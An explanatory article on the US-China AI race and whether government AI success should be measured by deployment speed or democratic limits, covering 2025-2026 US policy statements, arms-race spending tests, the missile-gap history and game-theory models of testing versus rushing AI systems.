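# The AI arms race and what counts as winning in government AI: speed of deployment or democratic values

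## What people mean by an AI race and by winning it

The AI race is the idea that countries, above all the United States and China, are competing to lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians cite it to argue for export controls on computer chips, lighter regulation and, increasingly, using AI in government as fast as possible. Some of them call it an arms race, a narrower term for a contest in which rival states build up military power unusually fast, each in response to the other.

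People who disagree about government use of AI fall into two main camps. The speed-first camp thinks that being slow is the greater danger, so success should be defined by the pace and scale of deployment (putting a system into real use, as distinct from developing it). The values-first camp thinks that government AI succeeds only if it respects rights, follows the law and stays accountable to the public. On this view, a democracy has lost what it was defending if, in order to win, it gives up civil liberties, which are the individual freedoms that a state may not override at will, such as privacy, free speech and due process. The two camps therefore often mean different things by winning, and sometimes by the race itself.

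### Three contests under one word

One contest is to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and their main needs are chips, electricity and researchers. People measure who is ahead with benchmark tests and with "compute", the total computing power a country can use.

Another contest is over diffusion, the spread of a technology through a country's firms, schools and public offices, or to other countries. The measures are how many businesses have changed the way they work, how many civil servants have the tools and know what to do with them, and whose chips, cloud services and models other countries buy. A country that leads in building AI can still lag in diffusion if, for example, a company keeps its best model for itself or a rival gets somewhat weaker models into more factories.

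Another contest is over military power, which covers AI in weapons, intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. It is the hardest contest to judge, because armed forces hide their capabilities and only fighting really tests them. It also depends less on frontier models than one might expect. Far smaller models can help a drone recognise a vehicle or predict when an engine will fail.

A person can, without contradiction, want to win one of these races and stay out of another. Beall (2025), in testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, wanted the United States to out-compete China commercially and militarily. But he said the race to superintelligence (usually meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything) "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested that a treaty might be necessary, if the two sides could find a way to verify it.

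### What government AI covers

Government AI means AI used by public bodies, from benefits offices and police to intelligence agencies and armed forces. These uses differ enough that an argument that works for one may be weak for another.

A benefits office, for example, might use software to flag claims that look fraudulent. The claimants live under that government and can normally expect a reason and an appeal. The office can correct a mistake, though perhaps only after a family has gone months without money. Because the same software checks every claim, even a low error rate can affect many people. If it wrongly flags 1% of 500,000 honest claimants, that is 5,000 people. A foreign rival gains little if an official spends another week checking.

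A missile command differs from the benefits office in nearly every way. An operator may have minutes to decide, an enemy is trying to fool the sensors, secrecy keeps most outsiders from checking the system, and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. Both delay and haste can kill people. Competition with another state affects a missile command directly, but it affects the benefits office only through the general efficiency of the state and the economy.

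Police and intelligence agencies fall in between, because a tool that an agency bought to watch a foreign enemy may work just as well on its own country's citizens. So when an official argues that "government" must adopt AI quickly because of China, it helps to know which part of government the official means.

### How the race entered US policy

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Its goals were for China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth about $150 billion. The planners wanted AI in manufacturing, public services, policing and defence, so the plan already covered all three contests. Many in Washington saw it as an open challenge.

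Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the following year, under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commissioners opened their final report, in March 2021, by warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies ready for AI by 2025. They also treated the competition as one of values, pointed to China's use of AI to watch its own population, and gave a chapter to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights in national security uses of AI. The idea that winning might include keeping to democratic limits is therefore about as old in US policy as the idea of a race.

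The emphasis shifted in January 2025, at the start of Donald Trump's second term. Trump revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's main order on AI safety and then signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also told officials to review everything done under Biden's order, undo whatever hindered the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

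The White House released that plan on July 23, 2025, under the title "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". It contains over 90 federal policy actions, according to Scott's *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a foreign policy institute in Washington. The plan opens by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its reasoning is that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. The White House compared this race to the space race.

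Of the three contests, this claim is mostly about diffusion, with model-building as the means and military power as one of the rewards. The White House named slow adoption, particularly in large and established organisations, as a bottleneck. It wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit from frontier language models to have access to them and training in their use. The plan also covers protecting workers and preventing misuse, but its closest thing to a definition of winning is the size of the AI ecosystem.

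Support for the race crossed party lines. In November 2025 Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a resolution that commends the plan and calls American primacy in AI "a national imperative". Coons' announcement, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), puts the US advantage in computing power over China at between 43 and 120 times. It gives no method for the figure, and the range is very wide. The figure also measures only the capacity to build and run models, not how well anyone uses them.

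### What politicians said in 2026

By 2026 the AI race was a stock argument in Washington, and statements about it had become shorter and more absolute. *Trump says US must win AI race* (IANS, 2026) reports that in July Trump said the United States must stay ahead of China in a technology that would matter more in the long term than the internet. His best-known line came on September 13, when a reporter asked him about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had said the day before that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Trump's answer that the United States is ahead and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He added that winning would help to deal with the risks.

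"Whoever wins AI wins" is hard to dispute, partly because it leaves out which contest he meant and what the winner gets. Other leaders framed the issue differently that same day. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but called losing the edge to China a national security threat. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, wanted action to slow the pace of development.

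Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has gone further than Trump in describing what a loss would mean. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, at an event held by the news site Breitbart, he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He added that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, a line Gonzalez (2026) quoted in the news site Semafor in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Taken literally, this means that civil liberties would not matter either.

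Two months later Bessent sounded rather different. Speaking in New York before a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said that the two countries would go on competing but had to work together to reduce the risks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected a new dialogue to produce shared testing methods and a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The change of audience and occasion may account for much of the difference. Still, a government that believed literally in "no day after tomorrow" would be unlikely to share testing methods with its rival. A longer copy of the same news report, on ChinaTechNews.com (2026), adds that Trump had agreed to the warning channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US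 lead. It also reports that the Trump administration now prefers to call AI in general "superintelligence", or SI, so an official who uses the word in 2026 may not mean anything as extreme as Beall did.

Coons is often quoted alongside Trump and Bessent. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026), a newsletter essay from October, places their lines beside his statement that the country's "prosperity and safety rests on our ability to win the AI race". Coons said this in November 2025, when he introduced the resolution with Cotton. In June 2026 he still wanted to win, but his emphasis was different. He argued in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Coons, 2026) that the military can keep its edge in AI "without running roughshod over safety concerns". Quoting only the earlier line leaves out the conditions he now attaches to winning.

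### Three answers to "what is winning?"

**Pace and scale of deployment.** People who hold the speed-first view think the winner is the country that puts AI to use fastest and most widely. They argue, roughly, that AI brings no military or economic benefit until it is used, and that organisations learn to use a tool by using it, so a late start sets them back by more than the months lost. Foreign buyers who build on one country's chips, cloud services and models will also find it expensive to switch, which is why Beall told Congress to get American technology deployed abroad before allies had to choose Beijing's. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025) adopted a speed-first AI strategy for the armed forces in January 2026. In Congress, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, comes close to the same position. His opinion article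 *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026), whose headline has America doing "whatever it takes", presents the race as depending on smart policy and not on government control. People can hold the speed-first view and still care about rights. They can argue that rights would not survive long in a world whose rules an authoritarian power had written, so staying ahead comes first.

**A technological lead held within democratic limits.** Others want the lead just as much but would not count it as a win if the government broke the law or abused its citizens to get it. For example, the bill that Coons introduced in June 2026 with Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, would direct the Pentagon to maximise its use of AI. It would also require rigorous testing before weapons reach the field, human operators who can monitor an autonomous system and switch it off,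 and impact assessments to protect civil liberties. It would ban the use of AI for nuclear decisions and for mass surveillance of Americans. Coons defended the limits on competitive as well as moral grounds, arguing that if the government punishes companies that refuse illegal demands, companies will stop working with it and China will gain. Republicans hold versions of this view too. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama thinks that America must not lose to China and that safety cannot be an afterthought (Yaffee, 2026, *Katie Britt*). Amodei has argued for a democratic lead with limits on how governments use it. People in this group tend to pass over the difficult question of what to do if a limit does reduce the lead.

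**Public benefit and rights as the goal itself.** Some people judge winning by what happens to people at home, and see a lead over China as at best a means to that end. In *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, published in TIME on December 4, Senator Mark Kelly (2026), an Arizona Democrat, writes that if there is a race, "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans". Under a bill he proposed in September, described in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, the companies that gain most from AI would have to invest in American workers, with a federal trust fund to support workers, jobseekers and communities. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, looks beyond economic opportunity in *Hopes and Fears for President Trump’s AI Action Plan*. It writes that winning is "only important if the American people are the winners", which includes shared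 prosperity, AI that reflects a free and pluralistic society, and technology that people can understand and trust.

Some who share this goal would rather drop the race. Scott objects to the White House's comparison with the space race, which had milestones that everyone could see, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon. AI development is continuous, and researchers have no agreed definition even of artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that people often name as the goal. "You can't win an AI race", Scott concludes, though governments can spread the benefits to more people. Elgan keeps the comparison with China but suggests that the winner may be the country whose population AI has damaged least, and he thinks China is ahead on regulation.

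## Testing whether the competition is an arms race

In international relations, "arms race" has a narrower meaning than rivalry or two countries buying new weapons. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. The rivals must be roughly comparable, and each must shape its foreign and defence policy around the other. Military spending must grow abnormally fast on both sides at once, and that growth must come from the military competition itself, not from unrelated pressures at home.

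The United States and China arguably pass the first test, as Scharre accepted. The other two are harder.

### The spending test in 2021

Wallace put the normal growth of military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%. Scharre thought military AI spending was "nowhere near" this. He relied mainly on an outside estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion.

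That argument is weaker than it looks, because 0.7% is a share of the budget and Wallace's test is about growth. Spending on a small item can triple in a year without changing the total much. Scharre's figure does show that AI was too small a part of the budget to be driving an arms race. He also noted that other scholars use different thresholds or none, although most look for an unusually rapid build-up of some kind.

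### The spending test in 2026

The Pentagon requested far more for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control (the systems that link sensors and commanders across the services). This includes $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". The $58.5 billion is nearly 4% of a $1.5 trillion request, though it covers more kinds of spending than the 2020 estimate did.

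The request for drones was larger still, at $75 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that $54.6 billion of it would go to one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had received $225.9 million the year before. Part of this roughly 240-fold increase is bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request brings all of the department's work on uncrewed systems together for the first time.

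The total for drones and defences against them is a better guide, and ExecutiveGov reports that it would triple, to more than $74 billion. But that total overstates the growth for 2027, because DAWG would spend $53.6 billion of its money over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. If DAWG spent the same amount each year, the drone total would grow by about a quarter, from roughly $25 billion in 2026 to about $31 billion in 2027. That is still an arms-race rate by Wallace's standard, but it applies to only one part of the budget, and not every drone uses AI.

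Congress seems unlikely to provide most of that $53.6 billion, which the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. None of the spending bills in Congress counted on reconciliation, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee offered DAWG $1 billion, and the Senate Appropriations Committee an additional $3 billion. After the November midterm elections, McDougall judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option (*Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, 2026). Later that month, Coons agreed that Congress had run out of time for one and said he expected a final defence total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

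Drone spending could still grow. Even $1 billion is more than four times what DAWG had. Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that in June the Pentagon was also prepared to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone money.

Wallace's test strictly concerns total military spending, and the same budget can pass or fail it depending on the starting point. Bloomberg Government puts the $1.5 trillion request 42% above the 2026 budget, which implies a 2026 budget of about $1.06 trillion. A final figure of $1 trillion would then be a cut of about 5%. But the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* lists $890.6 billion for the previous year's national defence authorisation, which leaves out one-off money. Measured from that, $1 trillion would be a rise of about 12%. The Senate Appropriations Committee called its recommendation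 the largest annual discretionary defence total in US history in real terms, but also pointed out that it was only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average (*Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*).

China's spending is much harder to assess. Its announced defence budget grew by about 7% a year from 2022 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. The Pentagon has long believed that China spends far more than it announces, but that does not by itself mean its spending is growing faster than announced. China publishes no budget for military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 343 of the Chinese military's AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is now old and is based only on contracts that outsiders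 could read.

So the answer has only partly changed. "Nowhere near" no longer describes what the Pentagon wants to spend on AI and autonomy. But Wallace's test requires abnormal growth on both sides. No public spending figures show such growth in China, and Congress may not fund it in the United States.

### Who is reacting to whom

Some of the US build-up is a response to China. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to counter China with large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. Defense One (2026) describes the programme as "limping along" by 2025, when the Pentagon folded it into DAWG. The build-up has other causes too. The Senate committee named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China, and complained that the armed forces were slow to learn from recent battlefields. The Pentagon might well want many more drones after the wars in Ukraine and Iran even if China had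 none.

The clearest exchange of moves has been over computer chips. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how China responded to US export controls by restricting its own exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and by announcing a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. Both measures are industrial rather than military. The fund was also China's third in a decade, so Beijing might have created it without the US controls.

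Wallace's definition also excludes build-ups that come from domestic pressure, which is considerable in the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. These companies gain from government contracts and lighter regulation, so some of the spending would fail Wallace's third test, even though their warnings could still be true. Chinese planners have to respond to the drones whatever Congress's reason for buying them.

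### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, rejected the most important race claim, that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that whoever gets there first will dominate the other. He argued that the competitors racing towards AGI are mainly American companies.

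He set out the evidence with Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, in an article for The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national goal. There was no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. The state wanted AI mainly for economic development. American companies cited the danger of Chinese AGI when they lobbied against regulation. Politicians have used the same argument. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

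Ó hÉigeartaigh's own claim is about what China is doing now, and he does not dismiss the fear behind the arms race claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader make its advantage permanent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubted that a race to AGI was under way. In October 2026, the two philosophers and Rendall concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though all three think an American sprint could change that.

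This argument calls for caution for two reasons. First, China's government and China's companies are different actors, and the head of Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology firms, has called AGI the company's main objective. Second, a state can hide a project, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, although a modern equivalent would need chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to conceal.

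A country can ignore AGI and still compete hard in the other two contests, diffusion and military power. China is competing in diffusion and has published a timetable. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council did not explain exactly what counts as adoption, so officials will have some freedom to announce success. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that Chinese companies are deploying "good enough" AI widely while Washington and Silicon Valley concentrate resources on AGI.

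In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years for companies in the AI supply chain. Most of that is finance for businesses, so comparing it directly with a Pentagon budget would be misleading.

China is also building military AI. Its armed forces have planned for what they call "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019, and want to speed up the work by 2027, their centenary. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, they showed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones, which is evidence of their priorities but rather weak evidence of what the equipment can do.

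Unlike Ó hÉigeartaigh, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in a working paper for the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Their views are closer than they seem if he means that the superpowers are competing over chips, adoption and weapons, but they conflict if he means that the governments are racing to build AGI, for which there is much less evidence on the Chinese side.

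### How the missile gap went wrong

The United States has misjudged a race before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts had photographs of only part of the country, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the leadership ordered a rapid build-up. Their forecasts for 1961 were far too high.

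| Source of the number | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US intelligence forecast, August 1958 | 500, in 1961 or at the latest 1962 |
| US intelligence forecast, February 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of the year |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later historical accounts | about 4 |

Several parties had reasons to keep estimates of Soviet missiles high. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the "missile gap", in the Senate from 1958 and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but he would not publish the evidence.

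Satellite photographs largely settled the matter in 1961, showing that the missile gap was in America's favour. The United States had several dozen ICBMs and more missiles on submarines.

By then the claim had helped to build support for a large programme. Kennedy's government sped up production anyway, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970. The false claim probably helped to start a real arms race, though it is hard to say how much the Soviet Union was reacting to the American programme, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want missiles.

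Some of the same conditions exist in AI, including estimates that start from what China could do and institutions that benefit from high estimates. But most of the missiles the Soviet Union was thought to have in 1961 did not exist, whereas anyone can download and test a good Chinese model. Such warnings are also sometimes right, as they were in the 1930s about German rearmament, even where the numbers were wrong. Officials can usefully ask whether a claim that China is racing rests on what observers have seen China do or on what its factories and laboratories could do if ordered to.

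### Whether arms budgets are the right place to look

A supporter of the speed-first view can accept all of this and still object that military budgets will understate the contest, perhaps by a lot. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Most of the money for it comes from private companies, and a model that a company trained to write software may also help to plan an attack.

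Scharre made many of these points himself. He thought that the larger long-term advantages might come from civilian uses of AI, because higher productivity compounds and eventually pays for military power. His example was the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7% in Russia. China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell from about a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

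That history is a good reason to take the competition seriously even if no arms budget is growing. But those gains took decades and came from factories, railways and skilled workers across whole economies. They are a much stronger argument for spreading useful AI through firms and public services than for rushing a particular weapon or police system into use, as the term "arms race" suggests. Scharre added that most private investment does not go into weapons, so counting it makes the contest bigger but less like an arms race.

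### Nobody has agreed how to keep score

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, has a more basic objection. In earlier arms races, people could count battleships, missiles or bombs to see who had more, though not who would fight better. There are many statistics about AI but little agreement about which ones matter for strategic advantage, so a careful selection can support almost any story. Rendall and his co-authors make a similar point, and worry that two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was stronger.

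Lewis thinks the mixed evidence points to a US lead. He says the US has twice as many private-sector AI researchers as China and almost three times as much private investment. He trusts company revenue and market share most because he sees AI as mainly a business competition. But by these measures, China could appear to be losing even while its AI spreads around the world. The Asia Society found that recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at release, at about a tenth of the price. A company that charges a tenth of the price needs ten times the usage to earn the same revenue, and one that gives its model away may earn nothing from a factory that uses it every day.

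## Deciding whether a rival's speed must be matched

Even if China is putting AI into its armed forces and public offices as fast as it can, the United States should not necessarily match its pace. The decision depends on what a country loses by being behind for a while, what it risks by using systems it has not tested, and how its rival reacts to seeing it hurry.

### How two cautious states can end up racing

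Scholars of international relations explain many arms races by the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another. The second state responds, and both end up less safe, even if neither wants a war.

Imagine that one state builds an AI system to find flaws in its own military networks, so that it can repair them before an enemy finds them. A rival's officials hear about the system and know that the same software could find flaws in their networks, but they cannot tell which use the first state intends. Even if they trust its present government, they may not trust the next one, and no higher authority will rescue them if they guess wrong. So they build their own system and, because they are behind, skip some of the testing. The first state's leaders see a rival rushing out a tool that can break into their networks, conclude that they were right to worry,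 and start to hurry as well. Both states have spent money, face a new means of attack, and depend on software that nobody has tested properly.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when other states cannot tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. The second condition holds for much military AI, but experts disagree about the first. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, threatening the enemy's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods. Even if he is right, a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government more willing to fire in a crisis.

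All of this assumes that each state would be content if the other left it alone. Many people who put speed first do not believe that about China. If they are right, reassurance will not work, because a state bent on dominance will take advantage of a rival's restraint. But they would still have to show that skipping tests leaves their own country better off.

### A game with two states

A game with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Two states each have a new military AI system, and each can either test it first or deploy it now.

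If a state deploys while its rival is still testing, it gains G from being ahead and the rival loses M from being behind. Deploying an untested system carries an expected harm of c, which is roughly the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the damage it would do. If both states test, each scores 0. If both deploy now, neither is ahead and each scores −c.

| Outcome for one state | Score | G=4, M=5, c=3 | G=2, M=5, c=3 | G=4, M=5, c=6 |
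|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys now, rival tests | G − c | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| It tests, rival deploys now | −M | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Both deploy now | −c | −3 | −3 | −6 |

When G=4, M=5 and c=3, a state whose rival tests scores 1 by deploying now and 0 by testing. If the rival deploys, the state scores −3 by deploying and −5 by testing. Deploying now is better either way, so both states do it and each ends at −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone does not solve it, because even a state certain that its rival would test would gain by deploying.

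With **G=2, M=5 and c=3**, the gain from getting ahead is now smaller than the loss that comes with it. If the rival tests, testing is better (0 against −1), but if the rival deploys, deploying is still better (−3 against −5). Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. A state should test if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Trust matters a great deal here, because two states that would both rather test can still end up racing if neither is confident enough that the other will test.

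When G=4, M=5 and c=6, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival rushes, a state loses 5 by testing and 6 by rushing too.

c can also be below G but above M. Each state would then like to be the only one that rushes, but would rather fall behind than have both rush, which makes this a game of chicken.

The decision depends on how c compares with the other two numbers. Someone who says "China is deploying this, so we must" is claiming that M is greater than c for that system. Trump's and Bessent's statements about the race are mostly about the size of M and give little idea of c. Even a very large M does not justify rushing if c is large enough.

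A minister who counts only the damage to the ministry, and leaves out the people a faulty system harms, will set c too low. The game is also biased toward haste, since a state collects G as soon as it deploys, whether or not the system works.

### Why a benefits office has no reason to keep up with China

A benefits office that wants software to flag fraudulent claims has the same two choices, but G and M are close to zero, because no American claimant or soldier is noticeably worse off if Chinese welfare offices get such software a year earlier. Skipping the tests still harms people, such as the 5,000 honest claimants wrongly flagged in the earlier example. So c is larger than both G and M, and testing is the better choice whatever China does.

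The office may have other good reasons to hurry. Claimants may be waiting months for money, and fraud costs taxpayers a lot. But those reasons don't depend on China, and officials can weigh them directly against the harm from errors.

Scharre's point that productivity eventually pays for military power still applies, and thousands of small gains across government add up. But the losses from thousands of untested systems add up too. The accumulated gains justify rushing only if they grow faster than the losses, and that economic claim needs its own evidence.

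By contrast, if a rival is already using AI to attack military networks, M could be large this month for the unit that defends them, and waiting a year for a perfect test would be foolish. Even then, the unit usually has options between full testing and none, such as running the new system on a few networks while it checks the rest.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

In the game above, c is a fixed number. In practice, competitors choose how much risk to take, and they may take more when the race is close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models that choice. It assumes that several teams are competing to build the first AI, and that this AI would be powerful enough to transform the world.

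Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. When e is 0, a team is equally happy whoever wins safely, and when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also uses these payoffs.

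Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.4 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up can overtake only by going below 0.4. Winning at that level would give the runner-up a payoff of about 0.4. Letting the leader win would give it the same payoff, half of 0.8, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

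The next table gives the average chance of disaster under these rules when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 4.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 27% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 45% |

More teams mean more danger here because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. Enmity adds to the danger because the runner-up will take bigger risks to avoid losing. The danger also depends on skill. If capability ranged only from 0 to 1, cutting safety could make up for almost any lack of skill, and even two bitter and fully informed rivals would face a 67% chance of disaster.

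*Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands may see little point in cutting safety, since the cut might not change who wins. A runner-up that knows how far behind it is knows exactly how much safety it has to cut to catch up, and the leader knows that too. By this logic, two governments that publish their progress could be in more danger than two that keep it secret.

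### What such models leave out

This model describes a race to build the first transformative AI, in which one winner takes everything. Most government AI is nothing like that, and the evidence that China's government is racing for such a prize is thin. In the model, a disaster also harms every team equally. When a government deploys a faulty benefits or policing system, the harm falls mainly on its own people, so the state has more reason to be careful than a team in the model, provided that its leaders care about those people.

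The teams also act only once, whereas real governments watch each other for years and can respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists other simplifications in its own race model. The model has two identical players, though the real contest also includes private companies and smaller states. Safety improves over time at a rate neither player can change, though real players could invest in safety research. Leaving out companies matters most for policy, since an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop American companies from racing each other.

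Later models qualify the gloomy result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a study by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but racing stops making sense for either of them when it is high enough, much as testing is the better choice in the game above when c is greater than both G and M.

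They also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found it dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because those teams race only once, so knowing that a rival is close behind is a reason to cut corners. When competitors choose their speed repeatedly, each can hold back as long as it sees the other holding back, and secrecy keeps it from seeing this. Governments face repeated choices more often than a single race, which is a reason to want more openness between them, though an emergency near the end of a close race could be more like a single race.

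*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. It models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can either race or accept the moratorium. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is small, losing safely is nearly as good as winning, so it makes little sense to risk a disaster to win. If W is close to 1, losing safely is worth little, and the incentive to race returns. Whether to match a rival's speed therefore depends a lot on how large and lasting the winner's lead would be.

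### The US-China talks of 2026

Governments can try to change the terms of the competition as well as compete. The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. This gives the United States a good reason to attend and China a reason to be careful about what it says.

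The first session of the U.S.-China AI dialogue took place during trade negotiations in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of the visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Some people had compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

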